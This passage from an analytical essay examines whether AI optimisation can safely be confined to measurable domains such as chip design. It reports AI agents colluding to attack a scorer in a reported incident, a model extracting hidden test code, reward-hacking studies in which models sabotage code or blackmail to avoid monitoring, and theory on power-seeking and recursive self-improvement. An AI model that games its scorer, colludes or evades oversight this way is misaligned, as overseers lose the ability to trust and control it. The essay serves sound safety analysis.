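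*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate were in contact with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task, but they took part because they thought it would help the group.

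OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions, and they took no payment for the work. They did not examine in depth the events that led up to the incident.

The agents harmed a company that had no part in the test while pursuing a score, which did not happen in the placement studies. The case is also unusual because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to break into software. An agent designing a circuit would have less reason to use such skills, and its operators could give it fewer opportunities to do so.

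Models may cheat partly because some tasks are impossible. *Kevin* found the most cheating when a model could not solve the problem honestly, and many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had no honest solution available. Chip specifications can also be too demanding. Verkor's design agent missed its target clock rate, although Verkor did not report any cheating. A company could reduce the pressure to cheat by rewarding an agent for correctly reporting that a target is out of reach, but this would not stop all cheating. ReLU is an easy function to write, and GPT-5.5 still took the shortcut, perhaps because it is hard to write a version faster than PyTorch's.

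### Whether cheating on one task changes behaviour on others

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might only become a less useful programmer, or it might become less trustworthy in general. Researchers found an early sign of the broader effect in an experiment that did not involve scores.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to answer coding requests with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear in a copy trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same flawed code with requests that said it was for a security class. The second result suggests that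 the apparent intent behind the code mattered.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known result came from eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they showed interesting behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to these about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences that did not invite a harmful response. In one, someone the speaker trusted had betrayed them. After training on secure code, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the sentence with the speaker ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it completed it with the speaker threatening the person with a gun.

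The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Three other models showed it in one of the two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour got worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the measured misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. For GPT-4o, much slower training removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

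These remedies worked less well when the training task was closer to causing harm. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models in a follow-up test worse on the alignment questions, and stopping the training early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of the skill being trained.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study that linked emergent misalignment to reward hacking. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on some of the programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The model learned to cheat. It also developed other behaviours that no one had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per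 cent of attempts.

Preventing the cheating stopped the wider change in the model's behaviour, and more varied safety training also helped. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that did not prevent the cheating. It involves telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it no longer goes against its instructions by doing so, and its behaviour elsewhere stays much closer to normal.

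In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail. The instructions described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct in other settings. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could gain influence by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than those that had not. Inoculation prompting reduced misconduct to about the level of models that never learned to cheat.

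The researchers also trained models on a version of the same tasks with the loopholes closed, and these models did not show the increase. Both versions were scored automatically, so automatic scoring alone cannot have caused the wider misconduct. The misconduct depended on whether the model was rewarded for exploiting loopholes. This is strong evidence for the proposal's defenders, as long as developers can find the loopholes before the model does.

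Jose and Stastny tried a more ambitious remedy, training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. When asked, the model expressed this view consistently, even under pressure. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Asking a model whether it has learned the intended lesson therefore doesn't reliably predict how later training will affect it.

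Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have been less successful. Several smaller open models learned to cheat reliably but became misaligned only in some runs or on some tests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 learned a wide range of cheating methods and used some of them on unfamiliar coding tasks, but showed almost no increase in sabotage or similar misconduct. The reasons are unclear. These models may have learned a collection of coding tricks, while Anthropic's may have learned something closer to a general attitude. The cause could also be differences in the models or in how they first learned about cheating.

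Inoculation also has limits. Jose and Stastny mention an earlier replication that found no measurable benefit from it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research in which three mitigations used in commercial training reduced misalignment, but particular prompts could still trigger what remained. A model can therefore pass a general safety test and still misbehave in certain contexts.

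### How much stronger checks help

Many exploits are easy to stop once someone has noticed them. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of cheating during training, including kernels that the program never ran or whose results it never used. The researchers used software to trace which parts of the code had any effect and a second language model to judge the code. *SOL-ExecBench* also combined automatic checks with review by a language model to catch its 589 exploits.

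Another approach is to measure more directly what users care about. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into the software that would use it and measures how quickly the complete AI system responds and how accurate its answers are. The programs that measure speed and accuracy run separately, where the kernel cannot change them. Hiding a kernel's work from a small timing test no longer improves its score, because the complete system still has to wait for the answer. This is similar to measuring the timing of a finished chip layout instead of relying on its wirelength score.

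These methods clearly reduce false successes in the results, but models may still be trying to cheat just as often. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a future model seems to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating is easier to trust when the developer has not trained the model to avoid being flagged by the detector.

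None of this shows that human ratings would work better. A fair comparison would require training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with automatic rewards and one with human ratings, then checking both for exploits with an independent test. The studies above do not do this. They do suggest that mistakes in automatic scores are easier to correct. Testing with one negative number was enough to expose the false ReLU kernel, and Zhang and colleagues could apply the same test to every model's answers. When a rater prefers a wrong answer because it is stated confidently, there may be no comparable test to reveal the mistake.

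Automatic scores are also more consistent. For example, TILOS's version of AlphaChip's cost functions matched Google's. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models rate the same 100 answers for alignment, the ratings agreed only moderately (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). But consistency does not prevent cheating, because a timer that a kernel has replaced can report the same false result every time.

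### Which problems depend on the type of AI

Some of these failures could affect any strong search. A simple program that randomly changed a circuit and kept the smallest version that passed its tests would also delete functions that the tests did not cover. These failures, like the errors in wirelength estimates, are weaknesses of the score, and restricting AI to measurable tasks does not remove them.

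Other failures depend on what the system can do. AlphaChip cannot replace a timer or read a hidden test, even if doing so would improve its score. It also has no behaviour outside chip placement that could become misaligned, so the findings about emergent misalignment in general-purpose models give little reason to worry about a specialised placer.

Most recent AI systems for chip design, including AlphaEvolve, use language models, which remain general systems even when given a narrow task. A defender of the restriction therefore cannot use this distinction to dismiss the evidence from language models.

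For these systems, the premise holds only if the AI cannot read or change whatever decides its score, a condition the proposal does not mention. A company could run the final equivalence check and timing analysis on a separate machine, using files the agent cannot open, and send back only the information the agent needs to improve the design. Detailed error reports would help the agent fix its circuit, but could also help it work out what the hidden tests contain.

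## Whether a system built for one domain stays within it

The argument's third premise is that a system set to work in one domain stays there, which includes staying away from its own scoring program. How plausible this is depends on the sense in which the system is narrow.

### Four ways a system can be narrow

A system can be narrow in its goal, its knowledge, its possible actions or its permissions. Its goal is whatever its score rewards. Its knowledge is everything it can represent, including facts from its training that the task doesn't require. Its possible actions are all the outputs it could produce. Its permissions determine what those outputs can do, such as run a program or connect to the internet.

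| | Chess engine | AlphaChip | General-purpose model designing a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Win the game | Short wires and little crowding | Meet the specification |
| Knowledge | The rules and how good a position is | Circuits, grids and the scores of earlier layouts | A large share of published text, including work on computer security |
| Possible actions | Legal moves | Grid cells | Any text, including programs and commands |
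| Permissions | Display a move | Pass a layout to the design tools | Whatever its operators allow, often editing files and running programs |

All three systems have narrow goals, but the general-purpose model can act outside its domain unless its operators restrict its permissions. AlphaChip could not learn to send an email with any amount of training, because it can only output grid cells. A general-purpose model can write the command to send one, so only restricted permissions would prevent it from doing so.

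Permissions are the easiest of these limits to change. An engineer can cut off a model's internet access without retraining it, and can restore it just as easily, perhaps by mistake. Permissions also can't be very tight if the model is to do useful work. Verkor's chip-design agent, for example, had to write code, run a simulator and read reports from several design tools.

### Why a narrow goal may not limit behaviour

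The AI researcher Steve Omohundro began his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Being turned off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it win more. Staying on and gaining resources are instrumental goals, which serve some further goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that a wide range of final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones.

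Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls that in a conversation in about 1990, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers.

Minsky's better-known example is a machine told to prove a mathematical conjecture. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains that the machine looks for the plan most likely to produce a proof. It is more likely to succeed if it converts the whole planet into computers and leaves nothing for people to use. The machine may correctly predict that people would object, but their objections don't affect its score.

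Even a modest gain in the chance of success can be enough to favour taking over a second computer. Suppose the machine has a 90 per cent chance of finding the proof on its own computer and a 95 per cent chance if it takes over a second one, but taking it over carries a 1 per cent risk that someone notices and turns the machine off before it finishes. Its chance of finding the proof with the second computer is then 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent. Taking the second computer therefore gives the machine a higher expected score, unless the score includes a penalty for theft.

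The chess and proof examples both satisfy the argument's earlier premises. Everyone agrees on who has won a game of chess, and a program can check a proof step by step, so in both cases the score matches the intended result. If Omohundro and Minsky are right, even such a score would not keep a system within its domain.

### What Turner's theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this reasoning into mathematical form. In the paper's model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

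A simplified version of their main example has four states in which the agent can remain for good. One is being off, one is in a room on the left, and two are in a room on the right. Over an unlimited future, only the reward of the state where the agent ends up matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and the "off" state gets the highest reward in six of them. Being off is therefore best for a quarter of these reward functions, and staying on is best for the rest.

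The general proof starts with any reward function that makes being off the best outcome, and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for another final state. The new function favours staying on. Since every function that favours being off has a partner that favours staying on, at least half of all possible reassignments must favour staying on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise this to at least three-quarters for the original example. The proportion can grow with the number of final states. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying at once the best choice in the video game Pac-Man.

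Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over many reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that is off can only collect the reward for being off, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in the better of two places. The higher of two such numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3.

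These results depend on several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy. Turner later extended the results to many other ways of making decisions.
- The larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future.
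- "Most" reward functions means most ways of reassigning the rewards, with each way counting equally.

The last condition matters because designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that rewards which avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

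In the Pac-Man example from "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", a dead Pac-Man stays in one final state, while a living one can reach thousands, so most reward functions favour staying alive. But all of those states are positions in the game. The model doesn't include the console's off switch or any other computer, so the theorems give no reason to expect a perfect Pac-Man player to try to control either. If the theorems apply to AlphaChip at all, they concern which layouts are still possible after each move.

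### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support fears of an AI takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The fear of takeover requires the even stronger claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

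He also tests the theorems by imagining Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe simply by offering them Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might see that counting sheep forever is much the same as being off. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support.

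Thorstad's other main objection is that the number of reward reassignments favouring a behaviour doesn't show how likely that behaviour is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reassignments that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. An AI system's likely goals depend on its training, which the theorems do not model.

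This objection seems correct, and it means that the theorems alone can't show how likely a real system is to seek power. It gives less support to the premise that a system stays in its domain, because Thorstad argues against a catastrophe, and the premise fails if the system does any serious harm outside its task. For example, a design agent that used someone else's computers without permission would have left its domain, even if it did not have the goal of disempowering humanity.

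Thorstad also expects advanced systems to understand morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. But a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system will behave on a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged that the attack was unethical and still took part. Turner similarly distinguishes between a system that knows what people want and one that acts on it.

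### Systems that cannot represent the outside world

Defenders of the restriction have a simpler reply for programs such as chess engines. An engine examines a legal move, then the opponent's possible responses, then its own next moves. With twice the computing power, it can examine more of these sequences, but they still consist only of chess moves. It can't plan to obtain another processor, because that would require concepts and actions it doesn't have. Omohundro's robot is a different kind of machine, because to resist its owner it would have to represent the owner, the off switch and its own hardware, and have some means of acting on them.

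The reply also works for AlphaChip, which affects the world only through the layouts it produces. More training might make it better at placing blocks or exploiting errors in the wirelength score, but would not let it take new kinds of action.

Limiting a system's knowledge to one domain does not guarantee that it stays within that domain. An evolutionary search produced circuits that worked as radio receivers, even though it had no information about radio or the computers nearby. The experimenters tested each circuit on real hardware, so the search could select one that used outside signals without representing their source. AlphaChip avoids this problem because a formula, rather than a hardware test, scores its layouts during training.

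A narrow program can also become part of a broader system. If a language model runs AlphaChip and controls how its layouts are used, the combined system can do anything the language model can do.

Nothing in a general-purpose model's construction confines it to its assigned task. It can represent its operators, its computer and the program that scores it, and it can write commands that affect all of them, though that doesn't mean it will seek power. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during METR's tests, it used ordinary programming skills that it also needed for honest work.

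AlphaChip is therefore almost certain to stay within its domain, but it is uncertain whether a language model with the same goal would. The risk depends mainly on a system's knowledge, actions and permissions, whereas the proposal defines safe domains by the system's goal.

### Limiting what a system knows

Some researchers have proposed ways to make even very capable systems narrow by controlling what they learn. Drexler considers a future in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands their inner workings, and companies will use them whatever the risks. His scheme would produce specialists as follows:

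1. An AI system rewrites itself as the smallest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects. Drexler calls this distillation.
2. Developers teach copies of this program general learning skills and then one specialism each, keeping track of what they provide.
3. A second round of distillation can remove whatever the specialist doesn't need, including its ability to learn.
4. Operators can return each specialist to a saved state after every task, so that it doesn't accumulate information.
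5. Engineers combine several specialists into a larger system that can do useful work.

Distillation should remove most facts because they take up space and are easy to teach again. A program can learn languages without containing a dictionary, and it couldn't deduce by logic alone whether its users speak Chinese or English. Detailed plans for acting on the world would require many facts of this kind, so Drexler expects distillation to remove such plans too.

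Drexler's examples of possible AI specialists include computer architects. He also describes a complete engineering system in which one specialist discusses requirements and sketches with the user, and another turns them into a formal specification. Others generate, simulate and score designs, and a curator saves the best in a catalogue. The specialists that do the engineering never need to talk to a person.

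Drexler acknowledges that engineers could assemble safe components into a dangerous system. It can also be very hard to judge what a capable system might infer from everyday information. He places circuit design and strategic planning on one continuum, because both involve finding means to an end. A system specialised in circuits would lack the facts needed to plan against people, but its reasoning might not be very different from a strategic planner's.

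The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has described a related idea called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would use tools that examine the model's internal workings to confirm that it isn't considering anything else. A model with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at deceiving people.

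Critics on internet forums have pointed out that even abstract problems reveal something about the people who set them. The choice of problems shows which technologies humans have, and the format may show something about how they think. One critic objected that a STEM AI would not stop another developer from building an unrestricted system a year later.

Limiting knowledge in this way would also remove the basis for Thorstad's hope that an advanced system will understand why giving people tumours is wrong. A model that knows nothing about people would have fewer ways to manipulate them, but it would also not understand what harms them. Developers who choose this approach have to rely on the model being unable to reach the outside world.

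### The exchange about faster processors

Participants in a forum discussion considered how this approach would apply to making processors faster. One thought that technology was a reasonably safe area for AI, much as the board game Go is safe however well an AI plays it, and that the human economy might be safe enough too, but that politics and social questions were too dangerous. He wanted to confine a model to a sealed-off computing environment, or sandbox, and control the data it received. He expected this to reduce performance little or not at all, so even selfish developers would have a reason to do it.

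The discussion judged whether data was safe by a strict test from a researcher known as davidad. Under this test, developers should provide only information that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where creatures quite unlike humans had built the AI.

The other participant replied that designing a better processor requires a lot of information that fails this test. The AI would need to know in detail how existing factories work, which tools are available and how compilers translate programs. It would also need an English description of what the processor must do, and ideally a conversation with its users about the trade-offs. A fully capable AI might go on to design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Only a few very narrow parts of this work would be the same in another universe. The first participant accepted that the loss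 of performance might be a big concern, but still thought it worth finding out how much a confined model could do.

Chip design since then mostly supports the second participant. AlphaChip does one of those narrow parts, arranging connected blocks on a grid. This problem is largely abstract, although human engineers design the circuits. Verkor's agent did much more of the work, and it started from an English specification for an instruction set that people had designed. People had also chosen the test program.

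Security makes chip design even harder to separate from other domains. A processor designer has to understand attacks such as Spectre to prevent them, and the same knowledge could help someone carry one out. Developers who left this knowledge out of a model's training would probably get less secure chips.

This is a stronger reply to the claim about performance than to the claim about safety. A model could know a lot about factories and compilers without being dangerous. But that knowledge comes mostly from documents people wrote for other people, so it would be hard to teach a model the engineering without also teaching it about its operators.

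### Limiting tasks and permissions instead

Drexler later put less weight on restricting knowledge. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes comprehensive AI services, a model in which many separate systems each perform a task for people. One of these services would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything without a single agent in charge. Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still keep to a bounded task. His example is machine translation, where programs learn from texts on every subject and broader knowledge of the world can make them more accurate.

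On this view, a chip-design service would be safe because of how developers train it and connect it to other systems, even if its training data covered politics. Drexler warns that AI services could still help malicious people or make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote for the research organisation Convergence Analysis in early 2025, combines limits on ability with limits on use. A bounded AI would have large effects in its chosen domain but very little effect elsewhere. Both inside and outside the domain, developers would have to work out how large its effects could become and whether people could stop them in time. Mateusz wants stricter limits outside the domain, because people usually have less control there.

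The post lists required and forbidden abilities for several uses. An AI assistant in a drug laboratory would need to understand scientific papers and design experiments. It should not be good at predicting or persuading people, or know how to copy itself to another computer. The required abilities are fairly distinct from the forbidden ones, so it seems possible for a system to have only the required ones. Mateusz cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an existing system that brings large benefits without posing a catastrophic risk by itself.

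A system that writes software is harder to keep within its domain. Mateusz would let a programming agent write and test code but would not allow it the ability to deliberately insert hidden weaknesses. But anyone who can recognise and fix a weakness knows most of what is needed to create one. The same is true of chip code, so developers could not rely on the agent being unable to do harm. They would have to check its work and limit its permissions.

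Mateusz distinguishes a model's abilities from those of the whole system, which can gain abilities from tools and lose some through monitoring and filters. Chip companies can therefore restrict a general-purpose model without retraining it. But Mateusz warns that such restrictions work only if the model isn't capable enough to get around them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they communicated anyway.

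Mateusz leaves open whether any system can be both capable enough to provide the main benefits of advanced AI and limited enough to be safe. The post's case rested partly on how uneven models' abilities were in early 2025. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. Developers did not design such gaps as safeguards, and newer models may not have them.

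### Whether specialists perform better

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialised systems usually perform best. If that is right, companies would adopt them even without a rule requiring it. One co-author is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks and a critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence.

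Goldfeder and colleagues start from the No Free Lunch theorem, which proves that no single learning or search method works best on every possible problem. A method does well by making assumptions that suit its task. With a fixed amount of computing power, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore beat one that covers many. Training on several tasks at once can also cause negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another. They cite AlphaFold's success as evidence, and doubt that an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry could match it on proteins.

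The theorem is less decisive for chip design than it sounds, because it covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern, while chip design tasks have a lot in common. Reading a specification, writing Verilog and interpreting an error report all use language and programming. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share an underlying structure.

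They also allow that a general system might match a specialist by sending each kind of question to a different part of itself. This makes their claim hard to test, since any general model that did well could count as specialised inside. Such internal specialisation also offers little reassurance about safety, because a model that handles chip questions with one set of parameters still has the others, along with everything they store about people and computers.

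Chip designers in 2026 use both specialised programs and general-purpose models. Specialised programs remain strong at placement. EGGPlacer had the best routed wirelength in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, and advice from the general-purpose model Gemini improved DREAMPlace only slightly. A company would probably lose little by keeping general-purpose models out of placement.

Other parts of chip design have used general models. AlphaEvolve, which relies on general language models, rewrites circuit code, and Verkor's agent wrote and debugged a whole processor core. AlphaChip can't do either task because it doesn't read specifications or write code. But these examples don't show that general models beat specialists, since nobody gave a specialist the same job and the same computing budget.

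Companies want general models because placing components is only one stage of a chip project. A general model can help with many of the other stages and pass information between them, while specialised programs place the components, route the wires and check the results. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for important uses, in which engineers combine the strongest specialised systems into a larger one. In current chip design, though, a general-purpose model often connects the specialised programs.

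They also do not argue for a restriction. They want AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at any useful task, and they measure progress by how fast it acquires new skills. Such a system could specialise in chip design one week and persuasion the next. It would stay narrow only while its developers kept it on one task.

How much a company gives up by using only narrow systems therefore depends on how much of chip design it wants to automate. Systems like AlphaChip would preserve most of the benefit in placement, and they would stay within their domain. Automating the specification, the code and the debugging currently means using a general-purpose model and relying on permissions to keep it within the task.

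## Risks that remain when the optimisation does what was asked

The argument's fourth premise is that success in the domain does no harm elsewhere. Suppose the score matches what the engineers want, the AI system keeps to its task, and the new chip does twice as much work per watt as the old one. Any harm would then have to come from how people use the chip, and one of the main uses of good chips is building more AI.

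### How better chips lead to better AI

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and developers pay for the chips and electricity that perform them. Better chips can therefore feed back into chip design:

1. A new chip does more calculations for each dollar of hardware and power.
2. Developers use the saving for larger training runs, or to run more copies of the models they already have.
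3. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, including models that write circuit code and guide placement programs.
4. Engineers use those models to design the next chip.

Using AI to design better chips, which the proposal permits, also makes the work it forbids cheaper. If a new chip halves the price of a calculation, a developer with $100 million for a training run can buy twice as many calculations, and a rival with only $50 million can afford the run that used to cost $100 million. The chip doesn't limit either developer to measurable tasks, so they could use it to train a model that designs circuits or one that tries to change how people vote.

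Google already has parts of this loop, since it uses AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve to help design its TPUs.

### Ricursive Intelligence

AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence to have AI models design chips that are then used to train more advanced models. The company described this cycle at its launch in December 2025 (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Goldie said it could "accelerate progress toward artificial superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone who fears superintelligence would therefore worry more about the company succeeding than about its chips failing.

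Ricursive Intelligence launched with $35 million from investors at a valuation of $750 million. In January 2026 it raised another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, with Nvidia's venture capital arm among the investors. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* pointed out that the company had no commercial chip. The case for investing rested largely on the founders' earlier work, not on public benchmarks or products.

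The company's most detailed published result since then is for a language model. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a general-purpose variant of the model behind its chip-design platform. This variant scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests AI agents on coding tasks, and the company says it cost $32 million to develop. The best earlier American model that anyone can download scored 80.1 and is more than seven times as large. The announcement includes no results for chips, and Infobae reports that the company has not announced new contracts with manufacturers or dates for mass production.

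Unlike AlphaChip, Ripple can write programs of any kind, and anyone can download it. A project to improve chips has therefore released a capable general-purpose model before producing a chip that anyone can buy.

Ricursive also has competitors, including Architect Labs, the company behind the Redwood chip (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*), and Agentrys, a start-up whose founder previously worked at IBM and Nvidia (Metinko, 2026, *Agentrys raises $24.5M for agentic chip design*). If Ricursive failed or changed its plans, others would probably keep working on the same loop.

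### How strong the loop could be

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. The researchers, who work at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, describe the analysis as a rough note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

| Loop | What AI improves | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
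| Software | Algorithms that run on existing chips | Experiments and the computing power they need |
| Chip technology | The design of each chip | Design work, manufacture and installation |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | Building factories, equipment and power supplies |

The software loop could be the fastest because it needs no new hardware. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can improve the algorithms again. The loop speeds up if doubling total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says estimates from past research could put the return below this threshold, but there is a good chance it is above it. It also reports Davidson's March 2025 estimate that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and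 could compress as many as ten.

The proposal would allow AI optimisation wherever there is a clear score, so it would also allow AI systems to make AI training more efficient. Engineers can measure how much computing power an algorithm needs to reach a given result, just as they can measure a chip's power draw.

A newer estimate suggests that the software loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and C the capability of AI models. In their basic model, progress accelerates when

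ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. The first term measures whether past progress makes further improvements easier or harder to find. The other two describe the feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find better algorithms.

Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.8 per cent. The total is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth slows down unless people add more researchers or chips. If a 1 per cent gain in capability instead sped up improvement by 1.4 per cent, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

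Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI models' overall ability. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest about 9 per cent since coding agents became available. Over ten points, that compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, compared with 4 times at 15 per cent. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find that the return has been rising, so the loop could pass the threshold soon.

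The basic model holds computing power fixed, so it leaves out the effect of better chips. Past evidence on chips suggests strong diminishing returns. In semiconductors, as in agriculture, the first term has been well below 1, and steady growth has required more and more research. If the term were 0.5, doubling the level of chip technology would make the same research team's improvements 1.4 times as large. But the level they add to would be twice as high, so the growth rate would fall by about 29 per cent.

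AI could keep chip technology improving by supplying the extra research. Better chips could also support the software loop, since algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power. A chip loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still matter if the software loop were close to sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues also say that shortages of electricity or capital may limit how much computing power developers can add.

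### How manufacture slows the loop

A chip must be manufactured before it can be used, while an algorithm can go into use the day it is finished. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says that designing a chip of the newest generation it lists costs $600 million to $650 million, and attributes roughly 50 to 70 per cent of design costs to human labour. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, so it has an interest in presenting design as a serious bottleneck. Even on its figures, AI that did all the human work for free would make design only two to three times cheaper.

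Goldie told an audience in 2026 that designing a chip in a week would make custom chips worthwhile for many more uses. Suppose design now takes 24 months, and manufacture, testing and installation take another 12. Cutting design to a week would shorten the cycle from 36 months to just over 12, so new generations would arrive about three times as often. If each generation were 1.5 times as efficient as the last, efficiency would improve about 11-fold in six years instead of 2.25-fold.

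That calculation favours the loop because it assumes that the gains stay equally large. Some past gains came from factories learning to make smaller transistors, which faster design alone does not provide. The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up all of the design work. In its launch statement, Ricursive promises to improve every stage, but Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that the company is aiming at the steps from synthesis to the final checks. These begin after engineers have finished the specification, the architecture, the RTL code and its verification. If those earlier steps still took a year, the full cycle would take two years.

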